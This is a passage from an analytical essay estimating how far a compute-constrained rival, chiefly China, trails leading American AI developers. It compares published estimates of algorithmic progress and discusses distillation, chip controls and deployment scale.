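The hard part is estimating *r*. The newest overall estimate for training is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), where the researcher Anson Ho puts *r* at about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If *r* and *k* are both 10, the delay is one year. Ho treats his estimate as tentative, and other estimates vary enormously.

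Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets only 1.6, but it holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of the improvement. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least compute that any developer has used to reach each level of capability. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews several older estimates, including one for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model.

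| Estimate | *r* | Delay when *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 4.9 years |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 | 3.3 years |
| Pre-training from 2012 to 2023, cited by Tadepalli | 2.7 | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 | 7 months |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 7 months |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400, but describes the method as unreliable. Ho worked on that paper too, so it is not independent support.

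Falling AI prices are a poor guide to *r*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but this is the price of running a model, not training it. Tadepalli explains that developers often use extra compute in training to make a model cheaper to run. Using the price to measure training would count that extra compute as a saving.

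The rival may also benefit less than the leader from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute in very small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If most improvements also save more in larger runs, *r* is smaller for a developer with few chips. But those experiments were tiny by current standards, and a Chinese company with a tenth of an American company's compute still does very large training runs. I expect this effect to lengthen China's delay only somewhat.

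### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current level of AI, but the leader keeps advancing during that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the compute used to train the largest models at about fivefold a year. If both sides' compute grows at that rate and *r* is 10, the rival's effective compute rises 50-fold a year. The rival then reaches any given level of AI ln(10)/ln(50) years, or about seven months, after the leader, and the lag stays the same for as long as these rates last. If the rival's compute stopped growing, the lag would lengthen by five months every year.

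Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The exact match is partly luck, given how uncertain *r* is. Chinese companies have also had help that the formula leaves out, including smuggled chips and distillation. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

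The lag is also hard to measure. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, because a model can do well on common benchmarks but be worse at breaking into computers.

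Finding better methods also takes compute. Ho notes that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a rival with fewer chips can test fewer ideas and has to rely more on copying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then progress about a third as fast, if its models were equally good at helping with the research. The leader's advantage is larger if it has better models.

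The formula also covers only the time until the rival finishes training. Using a model widely takes many more chips than running one copy, and Patel points out that a million AI hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand. A rival with a tenth of the compute could run about a tenth as many copies of the same model. *The Price of Progress* attributes a roughly threefold yearly fall in running costs to better algorithms, which would help even a rival whose stock of chips didn't grow. At that rate, such a rival would need about two years to run as many copies as the leader could at the start. The limit that chip controls put on how widely China can use a powerful model may therefore last longer than the delay to its first one.
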